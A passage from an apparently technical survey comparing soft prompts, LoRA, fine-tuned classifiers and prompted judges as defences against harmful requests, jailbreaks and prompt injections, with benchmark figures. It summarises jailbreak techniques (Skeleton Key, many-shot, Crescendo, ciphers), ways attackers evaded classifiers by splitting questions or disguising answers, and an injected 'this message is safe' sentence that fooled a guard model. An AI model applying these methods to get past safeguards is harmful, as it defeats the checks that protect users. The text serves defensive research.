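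A few vectors may not be able to learn every objective. When Chen and colleagues trained them on SecAlign's harder objective, no attack succeeded, but the model became less useful. They conclude that a few vectors are not enough for that objective. However, training 20 vectors reduced usefulness more than training five, which suggests unstable training at least as much as too few trainable parameters.

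### Refusing harmful requests

The strongest recent result for soft prompts comes from researchers at Qualcomm, who wanted safe models for phones. A guard model that checks every answer can roughly double the memory a phone needs. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, therefore trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors to make the answering model behave as though a guard were checking it. Training repeats three steps:

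1. The model writes an answer y to a request, without the soft prompt.
2. A guard model estimates α, the probability that the answer is safe.
3. The training program adjusts the soft prompt to make y more likely if the answer was safe, and a standard refusal r more likely if it wasn't.

The loss is:

−α · min(0, log q(y) − log α) − (1 − α) · min(0, log q(r) − log(1 − α))

Here q(y) and q(r) are the probabilities that the model with the soft prompt gives to the answer and to the refusal. Their targets are α and 1 − α, and each term falls to zero once the model reaches its target. Unlike the guard, which reads a finished answer, the model with the soft prompt must choose between answering and refusing from the request alone. To do this well, it must in effect recognise malicious inputs, although it doesn't have to output a label.

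Alfarra and colleagues trained LoRA and a steering vector, a single vector added to the model's activations at one layer, with the same loss as their soft prompts. They tested all three methods on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and measured the share of responses that a larger guard model classified as safe. Soft prompts had the highest share at each of seven learning rates, on models with 1 and 3 billion weights, and at some rates they exceeded LoRA by more than 20 percentage points. The steering vector made the 1-billion-weight model slightly safer but the 3-billion-weight model less safe.

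Several choices may have lowered LoRA's performance. Alfarra and colleagues gave it the same number of trained parameters as the soft prompt, which limited it to a rank of 2 or 3, while Chen and colleagues used 64. Matching the counts makes the comparison more even, but a developer with enough memory could use a higher rank. The low rank may not explain the whole gap, since Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3. The learning rates, which ranged from 0.0006 to 0.003, may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues trained LoRA at a much lower rate of 0.00016.

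The models were also small, had their weights compressed to 4 bits each, and were trained for only one pass over the data. Alfarra and colleagues defend the single pass by showing that training settles after about 200 steps, but they show this only for soft prompts. The result is more surprising because Lester and colleagues had found that soft prompts worked worst in small models.

Scoring only harmful requests is also a problem because a model that refused everything would get full marks. Alfarra and colleagues also measured refusals of 2,000 safe requests for their soft prompts. The 3-billion-weight model refused 27.3% of them on its own and 36.1% with the soft prompt, about the same as with a real guard model. With a soft prompt trained using a slightly different loss, the model was about as safe on HarmBench but refused 84.6% of the safe requests. They give no such figure for LoRA, so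 the soft prompt may have beaten LoRA because it made the model better at recognising harm, or only because it made the model refuse more readily.

The measured gains also depend on the judge. The guard used in training and the one that scored the results both belong to Meta's Llama Guard family. When Alfarra and colleagues switched to a judge from a different family, the base models already scored 92.3% and 95.8%, and the soft prompts still raised them to 98.3% and 98.5%. These gains are much smaller than the roughly 20 points the larger model gained under the first judge. The researchers did not score LoRA with the second judge.

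In *Sysformer*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with larger models. They trained five models of up to 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests and answer safe ones. They scored each by its refusal gap, the share of harmful requests it refused minus the share of safe ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. LoRA, at rank 16, beat a fixed learned prompt on both benchmarks for all five models. On one benchmark, for example, Zephyr-7B's gap was 73 points with LoRA and 33 with the learned prompt.

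This time the training settings probably hurt the soft prompt. Sharma and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001, both lower than any in Alfarra and colleagues' comparison with LoRA. On Llama-3.1-8B, the learned prompt had exactly the same refusal rates as the written prompt it was meant to improve on. In both studies, the method that did worse may have done so because of how the researchers trained it.

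Sharma and colleagues' own method, Sysformer, replaces the fixed safety prompt with one that changes with each request. A small added network uses the user's message to rewrite the prompt's vectors, while the answering model's weights stay fixed. Sysformer beat LoRA in five of the ten comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. Some of the margins are only a few requests wide, because one benchmark's test set has just 30 harmful and 30 safe requests. Because Sysformer trains a whole network, its success doesn't show that training a handful of vectors is enough, but it does suggest that a fixed prompt may be weaker partly because the same prompt has to work for every input.

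Adapting the prompt did not by itself help with unfamiliar jailbreaks. When Sharma and colleagues disguised the harmful requests with 16 kinds of jailbreak, models with Sysformer refused them about as often as models with the simpler prompts. They then added six of these kinds to the training data and tested four models on 28 kinds. The average refusal rate ranged from 48% to 73%, close to the 49% to 74% for the kinds used in training.

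## When does a fine-tuned detector beat a prompted one?

Fine-tuned detectors have beaten prompted ones most clearly when developers trained them on thousands of varied attacks and on harmless text about similar subjects, then set their thresholds using ordinary conversations. Most of the evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic. Their test attacks were usually absent from the training data, but many were variants of attacks in it. On some other unfamiliar data, larger prompted models have done better.

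### Familiar data

A fine-tuned detector has the easiest task when its training and test data come from the same collection. In *Prompt Engineering or Fine-Tuning?*, Trad and Chehab (2024) ran such a test on a related problem, distinguishing phishing web addresses from legitimate ones. They set aside 1,000 addresses from a public collection, half of them phishing, and gave them to two chat models in batches of 50. With a plain instruction, Claude 2 reached an F1 of 90.75%. Telling it to act as a security specialist raised this to 92.26%, and also asking for its reasons raised it to 92.74%, the best prompted result. The same changes raised GPT-3.5's F1 more, from 77.87% to 88.54%.

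Trad and Chehab then fine-tuned six small models, with 58 million to 560 million weights, on 9,387 other addresses from the collection. The worst scored 92.43%, about the same as the best prompt. The best, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights, scored 97.29%.

Trad and Chehab's best fine-tuned detector, GPT-2, had higher discriminability than their best prompted one, Claude 2, with almost the same criterion. They also tested both on sets with fewer phishing addresses. With 5% phishing, the F1 scores fell to 76.19% for GPT-2 and 59.15% for Claude 2, because false alarms make up more of the flags when attacks are rare. Combined with the balanced-set scores, these figures imply that GPT-2 caught about 98% of phishing addresses and flagged 3% of legitimate ones, while Claude 2 caught about 92% and flagged 6%. The resulting d' is about 3.9 for GPT-2 and 2.9 for Claude 2, with c close to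 0 for both. These estimates are rough, since a 5% set drawn from the 1,000 addresses can contain only about 26 phishing ones.

Trad and Chehab tested the detectors on only one collection, so GPT-2 may have learned quirks of it that wouldn't help elsewhere. Both chat models date from 2023, and judging 50 addresses at once may have made their task harder.

### Training data written from rules

A developer who wants to block new jailbreaks can't collect them in advance. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore had language models write the training data. (This is a different Sharma from the first author of *Sysformer*.) Their method has five steps:

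1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry.
2. A model without safety training writes requests on all these topics, and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. A program varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes with several changes at once.
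5. The developers add harmless conversations from other sources and fine-tune the detectors on the whole set.

The team fine-tuned two detectors from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. One detector read the user's input, and the other read Sonnet's answer as Sonnet wrote it. For comparison, the team also tested three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a prompted judge. One had only an instruction, one reasoned before answering, and one had 32 examples from the training data in its prompt.

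The test consisted of 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts used jailbreak techniques and text changes that the team had kept out of the training data, and some were designed to get past classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts without a detector and 95% with the fine-tuned detectors. All three prompted judges let more attacks through than the fine-tuned detectors did.

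In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the fine-tuned detectors raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and the prompted judges raised it by more. The fine-tuned detectors caught more attacks while flagging fewer harmless conversations, so a lower threshold for flagging can't fully explain their lead.

The 95% figure is for the whole system, including the detector that reads answers and the model's own refusals. An earlier prototype better shows what the input detector contributed. On a sample of real attack attempts, about 14% succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input detector added, and 0.5% with both detectors.

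### How fair was the comparison?

The prompted judge was the larger model, which makes the result more impressive. It also had the same instructions as the fine-tuned input detector. Sharma and colleagues trained the detector to complete a written prompt describing the task, so it had both a prompt and fine-tuning. The prompt includes warnings about role-play, substituted words and requests buried in innocent text, and an instruction not to be overzealous. The team found that completing this prompt worked better than a classification head, and suggested that the task information in the prompt was one reason.

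However, the shared prompt describes the policy in only a few sentences and leaves out the constitution's lists of permitted and forbidden topics, which the fine-tuned detector learned from thousands of examples. A judge might have done better with the full lists in its prompt, or with wording found by an automatic search, but Sharma and colleagues tested neither.

In one experiment, adding more examples to the prompt generally improved the judge, but it never caught up with the smaller fine-tuned detector. The examples were training inputs that the judge had got wrong, alternating between harmful and harmless, and the limits on false positives stayed fixed as more were added. Every example was shorter than 1,000 tokens so that many would fit, which excluded long attacks from the examples.

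Safety training may also have held back the prompted judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors from a version of Haiku trained only to predict text. When they started from the safety-trained version instead, the detectors did worse. They think safety training teaches a model ideas about harm that conflict with a narrow policy on chemical weapons, such as that any discussion of explosives is dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also been through safety training, which a prompt can't undo.

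### The same guard, prompted and fine-tuned

In the rapid-response experiments that Peng and colleagues published in November 2024, the prompted and fine-tuned guards both started from the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard 2 and used the same pool of imitation attacks. The prompted version had five similar attacks from that pool in its prompt. Fine-tuning used LoRA at rank 8, with one pass through the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.

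The researchers assumed that the developer had seen one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They tested on new attacks in the known form and on attacks in an altered form that the developer had never seen.

| Strategy | Known form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until it works | Adds translation, random characters and misspellings |
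| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or a Python script to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to start by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the user's messages |
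| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Writes it in Morse code |

Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on known forms and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over three answering models. It beat the five examples on both and increased refusals of harmless requests less than any other method in the study. Text-matching rules written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were nearly as good on known forms, but their effectiveness fell much more on the variants.

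This is one of the few comparisons in which both detectors start from the same weights, but they differ in other ways. Peng and colleagues describe resetting the threshold only for the fine-tuned guard. The prompted guard's prompt included examples of attacks but none of harmless requests. The fine-tuned guard was also trained on harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the refusal test used prompts from the same collection. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may partly explain its low refusal rate.

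Because both versions started from a guard model, the experiment also doesn't show how a general model with a good prompt would have done.

A fine-tuned guard can still follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. The original guard blocked every plain many-shot attack, but Peng and colleagues got past it with what was in effect a prompt injection. They added a sentence to each message stating that the message was safe and that its assessment should be "safe".

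### Why varied data matter

Fine-tuning's lead in these experiments depended on the generated attacks. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard only on the observed examples, repeated to keep the dataset the same size, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across known forms and variants. With 1,000 generated imitations per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. The datasets were the same size, so the improvement must come from the variety of the examples.

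Another method in the study has Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a short safety reminder for each known attack, and adds the most relevant one to the user's message before the answering model reads it. This beat the fine-tuned guard when only the observed attacks were available, but hardly improved as the researchers added imitations of them. A developer with a handful of examples and no way to generate more might therefore do better by changing the prompt than by fine-tuning.

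The imitations didn't have to be perfect, and some didn't ask for anything harmful. One was meant to request a bomb but asked for a household warning device instead. Better imitations still helped the fine-tuned guard. The attack success rate against it was about 40% lower when the most capable model wrote them than when the least capable one did, although the improvement was uneven. The other methods gained little from better imitations.

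Sharma and colleagues found similar effects at a larger scale. At the same limits on false positives, their detectors caught more attacks when trained on more data, and generally also when the program varied the data in more ways. Larger detectors caught more attacks too, and larger input detectors lost less performance on held-out techniques.

Harmless training examples were as important as attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained detectors with and without the harmless examples generated from the list of permitted topics. Including them improved the detectors' ability to catch attacks by more than 40%, even though the detectors trained on a general pool of harmless conversations in both cases. A detector that can't tell chemistry homework from a weapons request gives both a high score. To keep false alarms within the limit, the developer then has to raise the threshold, which lets more attacks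 through.

The permitted topics included ordinary chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as planning a bank robbery. Removing any of these groups made the detectors worse. The detectors had to recognise only chemical weapons, and the unrelated harmful requests taught them not to flag harm in general.

Varied training data are less useful when the labels are unreliable. Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks, which improved their prototype. They left these data out of the later detectors because many of the examples labelled benign were too close to the forbidden topics, which blurred the boundary the detectors had to learn.

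In reported tests, fine-tuning an answering model on attacks that had succeeded against it did not reliably protect it in new settings, such as when the attack moved from ordinary text to code. Fine-tuning alone doesn't make a model generalise, and the strongest results come from detectors whose training data already covered many ways of disguising a request.

### What the 2026 successor changed

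Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first looked for attacks that beat the original design and found two kinds. Some attackers split a harmful question into pieces, for instance across several functions in code, and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The input detector missed the split question, and the output detector received only text that appeared to be about flavorings.

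Disguises like these also make the model less capable. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. An attacker who gets past the detectors may get a worse answer, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

The main change was to replace the two detectors with one that reads the answer together with the input. Cunningham and colleagues made this "exchange classifier" by applying their usual input detector to the whole exchange, with no new kind of training. They then paid people to attack each system and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

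Later versions used less compute by running a lightweight detector on all traffic and a stronger one only on what the first flagged. In the final version, the first detector is a probe on the answering model's activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused |
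|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output detectors | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Too few vulnerabilities were found to rank the three newer systems. The final system had one in 198,000 queries, and the pair of exchange classifiers would have had about two in that many at its observed rate. The evidence that any of the three improves on separate detectors is stronger but still limited, because each system guarded a different model or faced different questions from at least one of the others.

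The final system refuses slightly more real traffic than the two versions before it. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 detectors, but the company's newer version of the old design refused only 0.073%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared trained detectors only with one another, so their results can't show whether a prompted judge would also benefit from reading the whole exchange. It probably would when answers are disguised, because the information missing from the answer is in the input. Part of the successor's gain may therefore have nothing to do with fine-tuning.

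### A probe that nearly matches fine-tuning

The probe is another reason to credit the data as well as the change in weights. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 with about a quarter of the generated exchanges, and using more didn't help.

A probe that checks an answer while the model is still writing it needs a score for every token, but the training labels cover whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often starts harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that part as harmless. The team therefore first averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, giving a smoothed score z_t at each token t. They then weighted the error at each token by:

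a_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where the sum runs over all the tokens s in the exchange that have a smoothed score. Tokens with high scores get most of the weight. The harmless start of a harmful exchange then counts for very little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. The smoothing keeps a single odd token from triggering a flag. Each change reduced the number of missed attacks, and using both worked best.

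The team tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It beat a small fine-tuned detector and almost matched the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and Haiku 4.5 worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

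With varied data and a carefully chosen threshold, a detector can perform nearly as well as a fine-tuned one without any change to the model's weights. But the probe used the activations of a more powerful model, and it was trained on labels from a fine-tuned version of Sonnet 4, though labels taken directly from the generated data worked about as well. A cleaner test would be to train a probe and a fine-tuned detector on the same model.

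### The developers' own tests

The three studies of jailbreaks share several authors, including Peng, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, and no independent group helped compare the detectors with prompted ones. Sharma and colleagues wrote the policy, generated the training data and built the attacks. They also set the detectors' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks in their own set as possible, within limits on false positives, so the 95% figure may be somewhat optimistic.

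It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the attacks were. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the work, reports the same 95% for a set of 10,000 generated prompts and doesn't mention that the techniques were held out. The output detectors even did better on the held-out attacks than on the full set. Sharma and colleagues explain that only the inputs were of a new kind, and that the more elaborate jailbreaks probably made the model's answers stranger and therefore easier to catch.

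A detector with a low false-positive rate on ordinary conversations can also have a high one on specialists' questions. The fine-tuned detectors flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. A chemist might find such a detector unusable at a threshold that hardly affects anyone else. Larger detectors generally made fewer of these errors when catching the same share of attacks, which suggests that the small ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

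Adaptive attackers have defeated both fine-tuned and prompt-based defences. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by its fine-tuned detectors. The system held for five days, but by the end of the week four of the 339 participants had got answers to all eight questions, one of them using the same method for every question. Expert attackers, using automated tools and considerable effort, later found single methods that worked across questions against the pair of exchange classifiers too. No prompted judge faced the same attackers, so it isn't known whether one would have failed sooner.

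## When does a prompted model beat a fine-tuned detector?

Prompted models have done better than fine-tuned detectors mainly on unfamiliar data, when the detector was small and trained on a single dataset. In most of these tests the prompted model was much larger, so its lead could come from its size or earlier training rather than from prompting. Few researchers have compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same model, and those who did mostly studied tasks other than safety.

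### A small trained detector against a large prompted one

In the most careful comparison, from October 2026, Alderete and colleagues tested an encoder and a decoder (a model that generates text) from the Ettin family, each with 400 million weights. The two models share their pretraining data and tokenizer, and differ only in how they read text and what they learned to predict. The researchers fine-tuned both models, with LoRA and in full, on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, a collection that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They trained the encoder to answer through a classification head, and the decoder to answer in all three forms: a head, a one-word verdict, and a verdict followed by a reason. They ran each combination with 15 random seeds, or nine where the model also wrote reasons.

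The prompted judge was Ministral 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. It was instructed to answer "unsafe" if a prompt requested harmful content and "safe" otherwise, and was given no examples.

All the detectors then labelled held-out prompts from Aegis and three unfamiliar collections. WildJailbreak is synthetic, and most of its prompts, both harmful and benign, are written like jailbreaks. ToxicChat contains real messages to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. OR-Bench has 15,000 benign prompts that look harmful and 655 toxic ones. The first three columns of the table give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of malicious inputs caught and the share of benign inputs let through. Random guessing would score 50%.

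| Detector (%) | Aegis (familiar) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, benign flagged | OR-Bench, toxic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 | 89.0 |
| Encoder, head, full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder, head, full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 72.4 |
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
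| Decoder, verdict, full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
| Prompted 8B, verdict | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

On familiar data, every trained model beat the prompted model's verdicts, some only narrowly. Of the four models with a head, only the fully fine-tuned encoder led by more than the smallest difference the test could reliably detect; its lead was 7.8 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the prompted model, whose score changes with the wording of its template. When the researchers compared its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" instead of reading its answer, it scored 78.9%, slightly above the two weakest trained models.

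On WildJailbreak, the trained models trailed the prompted model by 8 to 23 points. The prompted model was not a good detector there either. Its balanced accuracy was 77.7% and it flagged 4.9% of the benign prompts, so it caught only about 60% of the harmful ones. Its advantage was that it rarely flagged benign prompts. This was clearest on OR-Bench, where it flagged under 3% of the benign prompts and the trained models flagged 27% to 66%.

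On ToxicChat, three of the eight trained models beat the prompted model's verdicts. This may be because ToxicChat resembles the Aegis training data more than the two synthetic collections do, since both ToxicChat and Aegis come from conversations between people and language models.

Some of the false alarms may occur because one file in the training set repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts, which raises the unsafe share to 59%. The false-positive rate on OR-Bench also varied between runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of 9 to 20 points, so a developer who trained one detector could get a much better or worse result than the average.

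The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning mattered much less. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points on familiar data in every pair trained without reasons. Alderete and colleagues then tried six rates for each method on the encoder. Both did best at a quarter of the conventional rate, but using the conventional rate had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. After retraining at the best rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, within the two-point margin the researchers had set in advance for equivalence. The table uses the conventional rates, so the learning rate may also partly explain LoRA's lower scores on unfamiliar data, but the researchers report the retrained results only for familiar data.

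### Why a new threshold would not close the gap

On OR-Bench, the prompted model separates toxic prompts from benign ones better than the fully fine-tuned encoder does. The rates in the table give a d' of about 3.6 for the prompted model and about 2.1 for the encoder. The encoder also flags prompts more readily, with a c of about −0.4 compared with about 0.2 for the prompted model. A higher threshold could make the encoder flag fewer benign prompts, but it would not fix the weaker separation.

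Alderete and colleagues checked this without choosing a threshold. They compared the AUCs of the four trained models that have a classification head with the AUC of the prompted model, scored by its probabilities for the two label words. On familiar data, the trained models ranked prompts as well as the prompted model or better, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.93 against 0.86. On the unfamiliar collections, all four ranked prompts worse than the prompted model did. They also set each trained model's threshold to catch the same share of harmful prompts as the prompted model's verdicts did, and counted the false alarms.

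| Collection | AUC, prompted 8B | AUC, trained models | Benign flagged, prompted 8B | Benign flagged, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.90 | 0.56–0.77 | 4.9% | 20–50% |
| OR-Bench | 0.99 | 0.65–0.92 | 2.7% | 30–87% |
| ToxicChat | 0.95 | 0.84–0.93 | 6.9% | 4–17% |

An AUC of 0.56 is close to guessing, so no threshold can turn that ranking into a useful detector. The gap on ToxicChat is much smaller. The prompted model's 6.9% there includes answers that named neither label, because the researchers counted them as errors. Without those answers, it flagged fewer benign prompts than any of the four trained models.

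The trained models did slightly better on a collection of forum posts, with AUCs of about 0.82 to 0.83 against 0.81. But about a third of those posts also appear in the Aegis training data, and the labels mark whether a post is a jailbreak template, not whether it asks for something harmful.

### Training on reasons narrows the gap

Training on reasons raised LoRA's score by four points, which brought it level with full fine-tuning on familiar data. Part of this gain may be due to a poorly tuned baseline. The baseline, which was trained on verdicts alone, scored 1.7 points higher at half the learning rate, and the researchers did not repeat the training on reasons at that rate.

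Reasons had a larger effect on unfamiliar data, adding 11 to 13 points on WildJailbreak and putting both versions of the decoder ahead of the prompted model on ToxicChat. With reasons, the LoRA version flagged 29% of benign prompts on OR-Bench instead of 66%, and it caught more of the toxic ones. Its d' rose from about 0.5 to 1.7, so it had become better at telling the prompts apart, not just less likely to flag them. It still trailed the prompted model by about 9 points on WildJailbreak and flagged over ten times as many benign prompts on OR-Bench.

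Alderete and colleagues tested where the gain came from by replacing the reasons. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no gain on familiar data. Reasons written for other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the original gain, and reasons taken from any prompt kept 42%. The extra length therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and the part of the gain lost by swapping reasons must depend on each reason being about its own prompt.

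The prompted judge also wrote the reasons, so training on them may have given the smaller model some of the judge's knowledge of harmful requests. If so, fine-tuning on better data can provide part of the prompted model's advantage.

### Reworded injections

A small test from August 2025 shows that a detector fine-tuned on one dataset can fail badly when the attacks change. In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) found that the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 59% of the injections in their dataset. After they fine-tuned it on that dataset, it classified every prompt correctly. But when they changed the content of the attacks and kept the structure of the tasks, the fine-tuned model missed 85 out of 100 attacks.

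Wang and colleagues do not say whether the perfect score came from prompts held back from training, so it may reflect memorisation. They also report no prompted model's score on the 100 altered attacks. The result is evidence that fine-tuning on one dataset can produce a detector that works only on that dataset, but it doesn't show that a prompt would have done better.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues compared DataSentinel, a fine-tuned detector, with PromptArmor and PromptSleuth, which both prompt a general model. PromptSleuth has the model summarise the tasks in the application's instructions and in the input, and flags any input that contains an unrelated task. On DataSentinel's own benchmark, DataSentinel missed no attacks and PromptArmor missed 3.7%. On a broader benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, DataSentinel missed 66.7% of attacks, PromptArmor 8.3%, and PromptSleuth,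 running on GPT-5-mini, 0.1%.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark from another group, the three missed 48.8%, 11.7% and 3.4% of attacks. But DataSentinel flagged only 0.01% of benign inputs there, while PromptArmor flagged 3.6%. DataSentinel therefore has the higher d', about 3.8 against 3.0, although its estimate is rough because its false-positive rate is so close to zero. A lower threshold might have caught many of the attacks it missed. An overly high threshold doesn't explain its results on the broader benchmark, where it flagged 5% of benign inputs and still missed two thirds of the attacks.

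### How much of the gap is due to model size?

Alderete and colleagues' prompted model was about twenty times larger than the models they trained, came from a different family, had already been trained to follow instructions, and may have been pretrained on the public test collections. It also received up to 211 tokens of each prompt, while the decoders that generated a verdict received only the first 128, which truncated 81% of WildJailbreak's harmful jailbreaks. Alderete and colleagues conclude that their results show a difference between two kinds of model but do not identify its cause. They did not fine-tune the larger model or find a prompt that worked on the smaller ones.

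A prompted detector's accuracy depends on the model behind it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-mini made no errors on 100 inputs, while the weaker GPT-4.1-nano missed 44% of the attacks.

The November 2026 audit *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* found a similar pattern in decision models, a new type of model that takes an input and a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. It tested several of them on 150 injections and 150 benign queries. At the default threshold, the model with 0.8 billion weights missed 89% of the attacks. With thresholds set to flag 1% of benign queries, models with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights caught between 96% and 99% of attacks. Another model with 9 billion weights caught only about 80%, so size was not the only factor.

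A small fine-tuned detector can also beat larger models on unfamiliar data. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) fine-tuned an Ettin encoder to judge whether a model's answer to a request was harmful. On held-out data it beat Llama Guard 3 and 4 and a prompted Claude judge, all much larger, but trailed the two strongest judges. This task differs from detecting malicious inputs because the encoder read answers as well as requests, and the judges often disagreed about the correct labels. In the Constitutional Classifiers study, a smaller fine-tuned model also beat a larger prompted one on held-out jailbreaks.

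The best test of the size explanation comes from research on general language tasks. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier studies had compared fine-tuned models of about 350 million weights to prompted models as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They instead tested both methods on seven sizes of Meta's OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Each model received the same 16 labelled examples, either in its prompt or as training data.

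The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Training examples came from the standard collections RTE and MNLI. The unfamiliar test data came from HANS, which contains misleading pairs of sentences that share most of their words. A model that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other fails on these pairs. The table shows the difference in average accuracy on HANS.

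| Models compared | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted 30 billion, fine-tuned 125 million | Prompted leads by 11 points | Prompted leads by 7 |
| Both 6.7 billion | Fine-tuned leads by 12 | Fine-tuned leads by 9 |
| Both 13 billion | Fine-tuned leads by 11 | Fine-tuned leads by 8 |
| Both 30 billion | Prompted leads by 2 | Level |

The prompted model has a clear lead only when it is much larger than the fine-tuned one. At equal sizes, fine-tuning is ahead or nearly level in the same experiment, so the top row alone could wrongly suggest that prompting generalises better. Mosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second family of models, Pythia.

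These results don't establish that fine-tuning generalises better either. On HANS, prompted OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters all scored about the same, and most models prompted with MNLI examples scored close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. So at 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat a model that had learned very little from its prompt. OPT wasn't trained to follow instructions, and a current model of the same size would probably do much better with a prompt. The 16 examples are also far fewer than the thousands that developers use to train a guard model.

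A fine-tuned model's accuracy on HANS sometimes changed sharply during training, and 50 labelled examples from HANS were enough to identify the versions that generalised well. A developer with a few dozen examples from a new source could likewise use them to choose which version of a detector to keep.

### The same information in the prompt or in the weights

Prompting and fine-tuning still differ when the models are the same size. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either placed training documents in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same documents. They then asked it questions that required using the information in a new form.

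In one experiment, the model saw descriptions of invented celebrities, always with the name first, and then had to give the name that matched a description. With the descriptions in its prompt, it answered almost every question correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, because it tended to give names that had appeared as answers during training, whatever the question. Prompting also did better at drawing conclusions from pairs of statements. Its lead was smaller on simple comparisons between nonsense words, and it hardly helped with questions about categories for which the model had seen only one fact.

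Better training data closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model restate the documents and write out their implications, then added this text to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test and better on several others. Fine-tuning had been weaker because of what the model could learn from the original documents, and the researchers could correct this without adding new facts. Generated imitations of jailbreaks may help detectors for the same reason.

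This evidence applies only indirectly to detectors. Lampinen and colleagues mainly tested the recall and use of invented facts, with one model and no safety labels. Their prompts also contained all or much of the training set. Alderete and colleagues gave their prompted judge only a short instruction, so its lead can't have come from making better use of the same examples. The judge had to rely on what it had learned about harmful requests in earlier training.

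### Where prompted models stand in late 2026

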